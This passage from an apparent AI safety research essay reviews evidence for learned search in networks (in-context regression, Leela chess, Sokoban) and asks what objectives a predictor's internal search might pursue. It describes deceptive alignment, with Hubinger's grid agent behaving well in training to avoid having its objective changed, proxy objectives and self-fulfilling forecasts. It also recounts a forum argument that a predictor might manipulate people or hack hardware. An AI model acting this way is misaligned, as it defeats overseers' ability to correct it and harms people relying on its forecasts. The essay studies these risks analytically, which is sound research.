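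Good performance is even weaker evidence of search, because a chess player can find a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, either by working through the replies or by recognising the pattern. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a strong chess network that plays "without search", meaning that no separate search program helps it choose moves, though it may still search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it may have learned to look ahead as the chess network Leela did, because the two are similar in design and strength.

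Researchers often read a network's activity with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from that activity. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) warn that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. A probe for the king's safety in chess, for example, may instead respond to the number of pieces on the board. A probe may also work out the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe given only the raw input or an untrained network's activity. Only an intervention can show that the network uses what a probe finds, but it is hard to change what a network represents about the king without disturbing much else.

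A negative result is also hard to interpret. As in Wentworth's shopping example, a chess player may start from constraints, such as threats that any good plan must address. If a network does the same, a researcher who looks only for candidate moves may find none and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't search.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The clearest example of a learned procedure with its own criterion comes from in-context learning. Suppose a network receives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to predict y for x = 3. A programmer could fit a line y = wx by gradient descent, starting at w = 0. The average of xy over the two pairs is 5, so with the usual squared-error loss, the first step sets w to 5 times the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.4 gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6.

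An attention layer can reach the same answer without storing w anywhere. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these products to weight the earlier y values. The total is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling it by 0.2 (the learning rate divided by the number of pairs) gives 6. For N pairs and a learning rate η, the expression

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

is both the prediction after one gradient step from zero and the output of a suitably weighted linear attention layer, a simplified version of the layer in ordinary transformers.

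von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out these weights by hand and then checked whether training would find them. They trained a single linear layer on random regression problems and compared it with their own construction. After a simple rescaling, the average of the learned and hand-built weights had the same loss as either set alone. The two also failed in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with some damping, the loss kept falling just as it does in gradient descent.

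One layer is still weak evidence for an optimizer. The expression above is a simple product of an earlier x, its y and the new x. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines also learn this product early, and a network could compute it without doing anything that should be called optimization. Deeper networks provide better evidence because they have to repeat the step.

Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in the other, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 removes all the error in the steep direction but only a tenth of the error in the shallow one. After five steps, 59 per cent of the shallow error remains. The five-layer transformers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. Their outputs closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the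 inputs at each layer to even out the curvature. Early in training, the outputs matched plain gradient descent well, and they matched GD++ much better only later. The partly trained networks therefore behaved like a cruder optimizer with the same criterion.

These networks trained on problems that were already laid out as regression. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used plain next-token prediction instead. In the simplest version, each item in a sequence was a list of numbers, equal to a fixed matrix times the previous item plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network couldn't memorize the answer and had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far. The proposed internal objective is the squared error of a linear model Φ on the items already seen:

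L(Φ) = ½ Σ |sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ|²

The single-layer network again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter expression, with almost no effect on performance. In standard transformers with three and seven attention layers, prediction errors fell as the sequence grew longer, almost exactly matching those of the proposed algorithm after three and seven steps, respectively. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers.

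One of the transformers' mistakes also fits this account. Their first layers join each item to the one before it, which turns the sequence into a set of training pairs. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks an ordinary regression problem, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., the errors fell with more examples but stayed higher than necessary. The networks were joining each y to both its own x and the unrelated x that followed. An explicit least-squares program given the same faulty pairs produced a similar error curve.

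Researchers disagree about which optimizer these networks contain. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The multi-layer algorithm in the 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues also corrects for curvature, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

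Whichever method the network uses, its criterion, like that of ridge regression, doesn't depend on the answer's effects. It is also doubtful that the method counts as search, because the network improves a single estimate layer by layer and doesn't compare several. NicholasKees and janus note that people disagree about whether gradient descent is a search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It receives a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. It reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela's developers trained this version to match the results of tree searches by an earlier model. It therefore predicts what a searching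 program would play, and its training didn't reward it directly for winning.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They kept only those that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not, because simple pattern recognition is less likely to be enough to solve these. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent. They numbered the two sides' moves in one sequence, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

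If Leela looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activity at one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered position.

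Replacing the layer 10 activity at the square where the third move would end lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the most sensitive of the remaining squares produced an average reduction of only 0.55.

Part of this information travels through one attention head in layer 12, which often connects the end square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers also found other heads that follow the way particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

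These heads let the researchers test whether Leela uses the consequences of the third move. For example, if the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about which squares it would then attack. Blocking that information lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Of all the chess results, this comes closest to showing that the network evaluates where a line of play leads.

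Finally, a probe could read the third move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the network found the move's end square only 15 per cent of the time, so the first probe was mostly reading out information in the trained network rather than computing the move itself.

The evidence comes from positions that Jenner and colleagues selected for requiring look-ahead. Many involve a sacrifice that the opponent captures at once. The first two moves end on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, and the effects are weaker when the squares differ. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares lines.

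Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it represents several possible sequences of moves, not just one. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. If this holds up, Leela has the candidate lines that a search needs, but nobody has yet isolated the value it assigns to each line and changed the outcome by altering that value.

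Even when look-ahead is present, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move ends up with only some leftover probability. It argues that look-ahead still works on these puzzles, but the network's learned priors about moves override it. A network could therefore contain a search that has little influence on many of its answers, so ordinary-looking errors in a predictor that is still training don't rule out a working search.

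### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. The most-studied version has three layers, which run three times before every move with the same weights, and it carries its internal state from one move to the next. It learns from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Its developers don't give it a planning procedure or a model of how boxes move.

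The network solves more levels when it gets a few extra computation steps before its first move. That suggests planning, but heuristics that improve with repetition could produce the same gain. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plans themselves. For every square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activity than from the raw board.

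When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions on the board, the directions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Many paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the network first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. The researchers could also steer the player by changing the plan inside the network.

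Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels in their 2024 study. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90 per cent of the moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the activity this probe read, the box went in the intended direction in 49 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. The probe for the player's own movements scored 72 out of 100 on prediction, but changing the activity it read had the intended effect in only 7 per cent of cases. Both probes would have seemed to read parts of the network's plan if they had been tested on prediction alone.

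The player sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, despite the penalty for every step. These circles seem to give the network more time to compute. During them, the internal plan improved about 60 per cent faster than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers held the player still for six steps at the start of a level, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

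Despite all this, the 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. Taufeeque and colleagues had found a plan that changed over time, but not several plans at once or a value attached to each. Also, the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached a different conclusion by reading the network's weights. They found that particular channels of its internal state stand for moves in particular directions. High activity in a "right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Clearing the stored information in the 59 channels that hold paths cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent. Clearing a random 37 of those channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, while clearing the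 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network's weights show that it builds a path by starting short segments at the boxes and the targets, then extending each one square at a time. At a wall or other obstacle, the activity becomes negative, and the same weights that extend a path carry this negative activity back along it. This backtracking removes the last few steps and lets another route take over. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

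This case meets more of the requirements for search than any other. The network represents competing candidates and ranks them by their activity, and intervening on the selection step has the predicted effect. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starts. They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer that acts as an agent, and they regard it as settling whether such systems exist.

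The network ranks paths differently from the reward, though the difference is harmless in Sokoban. Developers penalised every step, but the strength of a path doesn't represent its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because a shorter path connects a box to its target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer route.

This is still a modest kind of search. The network applies a local rule over and over, with paths competing square by square, and doesn't imagine complete games and score the results. On zigzag mazes, the 2024 version with a modified output solved every size up to 15 by 15 but failed on all larger ones, however long it had to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues later got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, so the learned method was more general than the network's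 ordinary performance suggested.

### Rhymes, graphs and a single forward pass

Sokoban suits a recurrent network because the same rule can apply at every square and every step, so the network needs only one copy of it. NicholasKees and janus expected search to be harder for transformers, because they have a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. They also noted that transformers tend to form a rough answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones. If so, a transformer might alternate between improving a candidate answer and working out which constraints it violates.

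Leela is some evidence that these limits don't rule out look-ahead. Its 78 heads for knights, bishops and rooks are spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers. This looks like the duplication expected in a network that can't reuse a routine, although the heads probably serve simpler purposes too. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in a feedforward network trained on Sokoban, so a network can hold a plan without a recurrent design.

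Results on artificial search problems are mixed. In 2024 Brinkmann and colleagues found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer they had trained to find paths in trees. The same year, Saparov and colleagues reported that transformers have difficulty learning to search graphs (networks of points and connections). Such problems, like Vendrov's random mazes, should favour search because they offer few shortcuts. Leela presumably uses heuristics alongside look-ahead, since chess offers many shortcuts.

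For language models, the best-known case is poetry. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, plans rhymes ahead, much as a writer may choose the last word of a line before writing the rest of it. Taufeeque and colleagues object that the explanations in that work rest only on measured causal effects and hold only for the particular prompt. Their own analysis of the Sokoban weights applies to every input.

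Earlier work found that a language model's activity at one word contains some information about later words. Jenner and colleagues point out that that work did not focus on whether this information affects the next word.

A rhyme plan is also hard to classify. To predict verse accurately, a model has to consider how the poet might end the line. If a second line could end in either of two rhyming words, and each makes a different opening likely, the probabilities for the opening depend on both endings. So the model could represent possible rhymes because it is modelling a poet's plan. But when the same model generates text, the represented rhyme guides its own output, with much the same effect as if the plan were its own.

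### Prediction or reward?

The table sorts the cases by how developers trained the networks and by what the procedure works on.

| Case | Training signal | Kind of procedure | Do candidates compete? | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences (von Oswald and colleagues) | Prediction of artificial data | In-context learning | No, one estimate improves step by step | Plain gradient descent early, improved version later |
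| Chess (Jenner and colleagues; Cruz) | Prediction of a tree search's results | Modelling another system's planning | Perhaps; several lines are present | Unknown |
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues) | Reward | Planning over the network's own actions | Yes | Most of the benefit from extra time within 70 million steps |
| Rhymes (Lindsey and colleagues) | Text prediction, then further training | Modelling a poet's plan or planning its own text | Unclear | Unknown |

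The strongest evidence for search thus comes from a network that was never a predictor. The Sokoban network was rewarded for the results of its moves, so planning them directly lowered its training loss. A predictor trained on a consequence-invariant objective would lack this incentive. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku don't separate the effects of prediction and reward, because developers normally train commercial chat models further after they have learned to predict text, often with rewards.

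Leela is the most relevant case for a predictor like Scientist AI. Its developers trained it only to match recorded results, but it still learned to look several moves ahead, probably because its training data came from a search and imitating that data well required some of the same computation. Human text also contains the results of planning, but much less densely, and the words are usually less closely tied to a plan. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly and that their results don't carry over directly to language models.

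Whether Leela counts as a model of another planner also depends on how people use it. The network computes where moves lead and outputs a probability for each move. It is a forecaster if its user wants to know what a strong program would play, but the same computation chooses actions, with no change to the network, if the user plays the most probable move. This makes it easy to picture Hubinger and colleagues' worry that a system could reuse its model of optimizers to optimize, although Leela's look-ahead covers only the chessboard, not the effects of publishing a forecast.

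### At what point in training?

Of these studies, only those on regression transformers and Sokoban networks followed a network through training, so the others provide limited evidence about predictors that have not converged. Jenner and colleagues examined one finished version of Leela, so their results don't show whether look-ahead formed early or late in training. The work on rhymes has the same limitation.

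In the two-layer version of the regression transformers' task, von Oswald and colleagues presented x and y as separate tokens, so the network had to join each pair before it could learn from them. Training took about ten times as long as before, and its speed varied widely between random starts. Shortly before the loss dropped to the level of one gradient step, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. So the network built one part of the procedure first, and its performance jumped when the rest was in place. This resembles the worry that a search may bring little benefit until most of it exists, though this procedure had only two parts.

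For Sokoban, the main measurement is behavioural. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network's success rate with and without eight extra steps of computation at different points in training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that on medium levels the network had developed better heuristics for when to stop and compute. Bush and colleagues, who trained their own network for 250 million steps, found that internal plans emerged alongside the ability to benefit from extra computation. If the two networks learned at a similar pace, the plans took shape in roughly the first quarter of that run and kept improving afterwards.

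In both families of networks, a partly trained network contained a working but weaker version of the final procedure. This is what the compression argument predicts for an intermediate predictor, and it counts against the idea that search can appear only at the very end of training. But the researchers chose both tasks because planning or fitting is nearly the only way to do well at them. A text predictor can first lower its loss in many other ways, and none of these studies tested a language model for planning at successive checkpoints.

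## What would an early search procedure aim at?

If a half-trained text predictor contains a working search, how dangerous that search is depends on its internal objective, the criterion it uses to compare candidates. On almost every training example, a search for the hypothesis that best fits the evidence could give the same output as a search for the answer with the best effects.

Training adjusts the weights according to the outputs, so it can't select an internal objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and training rewards light. An optimizer that maximises button presses then behaves exactly like one that maximises light, so both earn the same reward. An attentive observer could tell from the delay that the reward is for the light, but the delay doesn't make training favour the optimizer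 with that objective.

### Four possible objectives

Suppose a predictor has to estimate the probability that a bank will fail within a month. Based on the evidence, the probability is 10 per cent if the forecast does not affect whether the bank fails.

The search might aim to fit the current context. If the input lists fifty other banks, their reserves and whether they failed, the search looks for the rule that best fits those fifty and applies it to the new one. Ordinary prediction training rewards this, because a network that has worked out the pattern in the first half of a document predicts the second half better. On unfamiliar inputs, such a search extends whatever pattern it finds and may be badly wrong, as happened with the regression transformers that paired numbers with the wrong neighbours, but the error doesn't depend on what anyone will do with the forecast.

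Training on human text could instead produce a search that uses the aims of whoever is writing. A bank's press officer wants to reassure the public, while a speculator betting against the bank wants to alarm people. A network predicts each of them better if it can work out which words would serve their purpose. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building AI systems that accept correction, distinguishes goal-seeking in the text a model outputs from goal-seeking by the model itself. A model can write a letter as the speculator without any stake in the bank. But on unfamiliar inputs it may model the wrong person, and a reader who follows the letter's advice still carries out the speculator's plan. The essay accepts that even an ideal predictor could output covertly dangerous instructions in this way.

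A writer's aim that the network models would become the network's own if the network applied it regardless of who was writing. Log loss penalises this wherever writers' aims differ, because a network that assumes a press officer's purpose will badly predict what a speculator writes. The penalty is much weaker for drives that nearly all writers share. Bengio and colleagues think that training on human text plausibly leads a network to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

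A search could also aim at the predictor's own measured accuracy, for which log loss seems the obvious signal, but "accuracy" is ambiguous when a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that publishing a 10 per cent forecast of a bank's failure leaves the risk at 10 per cent, while publishing a 99 per cent forecast starts a run that makes failure 99 per cent likely. Either forecast is correct once published, but the expected log loss is 0.325 nats for the first and only 0.056 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A search that ignores the forecast's influence would select 10 per cent, while a search for the best score measured after publication would select 99 per cent and so cause the run.

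Training on past records can't distinguish between these two searches if both treat the recorded outcomes as settled, because no forecast can change those outcomes. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* assumes there are no self-fulfilling forecasts when it describes an ideal predictor, because they would let the predictor choose among equally valid answers based on their effects. In Scientist AI, the surrounding software makes that choice using explicit criteria that people can audit.

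Finally, the search might favour some state of the world, such as the bank's survival. To prevent a run, it would then report that the bank was unlikely to fail, whatever the evidence. Training that rewards outcomes could produce this objective directly. Training on a fixed set of records has no such reward, but a developer could introduce one by keeping whichever checkpoint's published forecasts turned out best, a practice Bengio and colleagues forbid. Later training on human ratings could also produce the objective, since it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

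| Internal objective | Training signal that could produce it | Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Do answers depend on their effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the current context | Later text that follows the pattern of earlier text | Extends the best-fitting pattern, even if it is the wrong one | No |
| Aims of a modelled person | Text by people with plans | Models the wrong person, or applies shared human drives too widely | Only as that person's words would |
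| Measured accuracy | Log loss, if the search counts its own influence on the score | Prefers forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict | Yes |
| A state of the world | Rewards or selection based on outcomes | Shifts its answers towards whatever promotes that state | Yes |

Learning to fit the context or to model people's aims directly lowers the loss in ordinary prediction training. This training gives no comparable advantage to the objectives in the last two rows over a search that ignores its own effects. An early search in a predictor would therefore be more likely to have one of the first two objectives. This is an inference from the training signal, and nobody has measured it in a language model.

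### An objective that is only approximately right

Let S(q, x) be the expected log loss of forecast q on query x. Let C(q, x) be the score that the internal search gives the same forecast, with lower scores better. The internal objective is approximately right if C and S put the candidate forecasts in the same order on common queries and in a different order on rare ones. The scores themselves don't have to match. On common queries the search returns the forecast with the lowest expected log loss, even if C measures something quite unlike accuracy. If the rare queries make up a share δ of training, and the search's choice costs an extra c nats on each of them, the average loss rises by

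δ × c

For example, C might measure how far a forecast is from what a well-informed official would say in public. Officials are usually right, so on most questions C ranks forecasts much as log loss does. But when a large bank is about to collapse, an official may keep reassuring the public to avoid a run, and the search then selects a forecast that puts the probability of collapse far too low.

Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of objective a proxy. Their example is a robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but starts vacuuming the soil in the flowerpots once it finds that easier. They use "approximate alignment" for a separate problem, where the network can only represent the training objective inexactly, for example because it is too small.

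A mistaken belief can also hide a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans until it learns that the dirt still exists. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a planner with a biased measure of reward pursues the wrong goal more competently as its model of the world improves. If an intermediate predictor had such an objective, its average loss could fall while the harm it could do increased.

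There is some reason to expect an early search procedure to aim at proxies. In the dust example, the robot needs to know how its actions affect dust. To aim at a clean floor, it would also need to know how dust relates to cleanliness, which helps little until it has learned the effects of its actions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest, informally, that a learned optimizer may first become competent at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the training objective.

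### How much room does the residual loss leave?

A search that gives a near-certain event a probability of 0.7 per cent makes an error of 5 nats. If it does this on one query in a million, it adds only 0.000005 nats to the average loss. If each token counts as a query, 32,000 separate deviations of this size would together add about 0.16 nats, as much as Chinchilla's entire residual loss.

In deployment, the same queries may come up often. A guardrail that checks ten million actions a day would make the mistake ten times a day even if harmful plans were no more common than in training, and more often if somebody worked out which plans it lets through.

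Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a related result for agents that learn from rewards. They scale total reward to between 0 and 1 and assume that training gets within ε of the best possible average. In a share α of training situations, called "revealing" here, an agent that pursues the proxy can lose more than some amount C of reward. In the rest it loses nothing. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best training average pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If revealing situations make up a share β of deployment, that policy's average reward in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

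An agent can lose at most 1 in any situation, but a predictor's log loss has no upper limit. For a predictor, the share of training queries on which it deviates (δ) times the loss from each error (c) must therefore be no larger than the residual loss (ε). With a residual loss of 0.16 nats and errors of 5 nats, the deviating queries could make up as much as 3.2 per cent of training.

None of this shows that training would produce such a deviation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterise only what is possible, not which nearly optimal policies training tends to find. Misremembered dates and blurred probabilities could account for the same gap from optimal performance, and the order in which networks learn is a reason to expect such errors. Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on the claim that dangerous deviations are rare among predictors with the same loss.

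The deviation is also easier to detect in training than the small average suggests. If it occurs on one token in a million, it occurs on 1.4 million tokens over Chinchilla's training run. With about 2 million tokens per weight update, as in Pythia's training, each update would include roughly two of these tokens, and each would push the weights towards a better answer. The deviation would have to be much rarer to avoid this pressure. A type of query that makes up one token in ten trillion would probably never appear in Chinchilla's run, but a service that processed a trillion tokens a day would receive one about every ten days.

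### Does more training correct the objective?

People who expect further training to correct an early objective point out that gradient descent keeps changing the weights as long as a small change lowers the loss. If an objective raises the loss on some queries, training on those queries pushes against it, and a longer run includes more of them. Some of the regression transformers stopped using ridge regression in this way once memorizing their tasks predicted better.

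But those with large pools of tasks kept it, even though this raised their training loss somewhat. The pressure to correct an error depends on how much the correction would lower the loss. An error that adds 0.01 nats on one query in ten raises the average loss by 0.001 nats, 200 times as much as the rare deviation above, so a developer with a limited budget may stop training before the rare deviation is corrected.

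Training can also correct the answer without correcting the objective. It could add a heuristic that identifies failing banks and overrides the search, which would still select for official reassurance everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an update after a mistake might even improve the optimizer's planning, so that it stops making mistakes that training can detect.

They also think a proxy can be worth keeping. Humans evolved to avoid pain, which takes little thought. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Similarly, a network with a fixed amount of computation per answer may predict better with a proxy that is quick to compute than with the exact objective, because it has more computation left to find better answers. Many proxies are also shorter to describe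 than the exact objective. The Sokoban network's way of ranking paths is a proxy that lasted to the end of training.

Deceptive alignment is a more worrying reason an objective might persist. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a learned optimizer that performs well in training to avoid having its objective changed. In their toy example, an agent plays five rounds on a small grid, and training can change it only after the first two. Training rewards corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it can go to B in the remaining three, whereas going to B in the first round leads training to change its objective, and it never goes there again.

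Once an optimizer behaves like this, its objective no longer affects its training performance, so training does little to change it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as "crystallizing". More training then makes the optimizer better at identifying what training rewards, while its objective stays much the same.

A search procedure that behaved well in training only to avoid being modified would need an objective that covers what happens after later weight updates, a model of what training selects for, and an expectation that training will stop being a threat. A text predictor could easily learn what training selects for from documents that describe how developers train such systems. It might also learn from them that training ends. An objective that reaches beyond the next update is much harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues think it would most plausibly come from training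 in which actions have lasting consequences, but a predictor's answer to one training example has no effect on the next. Scientist AI's predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes plans that span several queries harder to carry out.

A search that aims to fit the context or score well on a single forecast gains nothing by behaving well until training is over, because both aims end with the current query. The danger is greater if the search aims at a lasting state of the world or at accuracy on all future forecasts. Even then, a half-trained optimizer might show its aim in its behavior. In the grid example, an agent that can't tell which round it is in does best by going to B some of the time, and gradient descent can correct for each visit during training.

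Hubinger and colleagues describe a race between training, which adjusts the optimizer's objective, and the optimizer, which learns what training rewards. They add that deception takes computation that an honest optimizer could use for the task, though on complex tasks the extra computation may be small. They call the whole analysis speculative, but it suggests that an early objective is more likely to persist because it barely hurts performance in training than because a half-trained network is hiding it.

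### Would a predictor become a consequentialist?

The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a capable enough predictor would start to plan over its effects even if it learned only from past data. A consequentialist here is a system that pursues its objective like an expected-utility maximiser and considers every way of achieving it, including giving manipulative answers and hacking its own hardware. For example, a system scored on how well it predicts a camera's images would get the best score by taking control of the camera and feeding it a blank picture forever.

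The author accepts that developers would train the system on fixed data and never act on its answers during training, so it could never practise manipulation. The argument relies instead on generality. To predict well, the system must constantly decide which inputs to examine and which calculations to continue, and training has shaped those decisions to serve accuracy. If the system later becomes able to get more computing power by breaking into other machines, the author assumes by default that it would use that ability for accuracy too, since this naturally extends the pattern, but admits that generality doesn't logically require it.

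A commenter replied that developers make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and then extending it to new ones. We can write L_m(μ) for the loss of predictor μ on the data that would arise if developers deployed predictor m. Training changes μ while keeping the data fixed, so it doesn't minimise L_μ(μ), where changing the predictor also changes what it has to predict.

In the bank example, if the records come from a world with the forecast of 10 per cent, the best-fitting answer is 10 per cent. If they come from a world with the forecast of 99 per cent, the best-fitting answer is 99 per cent. Training never compares the loss of 0.325 in one world with the loss of 0.056 in the other. The commenter proposed judging a predictor by

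L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min over m of L_μ(m)

which subtracts the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve in the same world. Both forecasts then score zero, so making the bank easier to predict brings no advantage.

The commenter also considered what would happen if part of a network began to give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Suppose it put the chance of failure at 99 per cent during training, on records where 10 per cent of such banks failed. This would raise the loss by an average of 3.8 nats per query, and gradient descent would weaken whatever produced the answer. The later benefit could outweigh that loss if training rewarded it, but training on fixed data doesn't.

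The author objected that a system could also reach an L* of zero by making the world so random that no predictor could do better than chance. The commenter answered that training wouldn't lead there, because gradient descent would favour predicting any remaining pattern over adding to the randomness.

The author's other objection was deceptive alignment. An inner optimizer would behave like a harmless predictor while it was too weak to do anything else, then pretend to be one once it understood its situation. The commenter replied that the same argument applies to a system that predicts well in training and afterwards only crashes, or only displays a picture of a paperclip. All of these systems have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to expect the inner optimizer in particular. Gradient descent would also have to pass through imperfect versions that sometimes mistake training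 for deployment and get corrected. The commenter accepted that these corrections might teach deception, but thought a system could learn to stop planning far more easily than it could learn to plan without getting caught.

The commenter has the stronger argument about training. Fitting past data does not create a drive to influence the future, and it penalises any network that acts on such a drive during training. However, a search that aims at measured accuracy is a less arbitrary possibility than a system that crashes after deployment. It uses abilities that a good forecaster already has, and it avoids the 3.8-nat penalty if it correctly treats past outcomes as settled. The author's argument from generality applies to this case, where training neither rewards nor penalises the search, but neither side had evidence about what a network would do.

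### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Most of the experimental evidence on wrong objectives comes from agents that learn from rewards. In goal misgeneralization, such an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in simple video games. In one of them, CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

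The same thing happened with other cues. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In a maze with keys and chests, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful.

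Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In their own mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents in two of the three games kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the third game, about 1 per cent was enough, and training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust.

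These results are evidence against the view that continued training reliably removes a wrong objective. The agents kept their proxies even though this reduced their performance by far more than five parts in a million on levels they saw throughout training.

However, the experiments measured behaviour, not internal search. Langosco and colleagues call a policy goal-directed if modelling it as an agent pursuing some reward explains its behaviour better than modelling it as an unoptimized device. A collection of heuristics that always moves right could pass that test. The CoinRun network had one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and the two learned different proxies. The estimator, which is the closest thing to a predictor in these experiments, wrongly associated reward with a location, and it did not need an aim of its own to make that mistake.

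When two criteria agree on nearly all of the training data, the data can't determine which one a network learns, and the network may learn the easier one. This finding carries over to predictors, and it applies to officials' public statements as much as to coins. But the experiments don't show that a predictor's criterion would concern the state of the world. The agents learned to bring about outcomes because training rewarded them for outcomes, which a consequence-invariant objective doesn't do.

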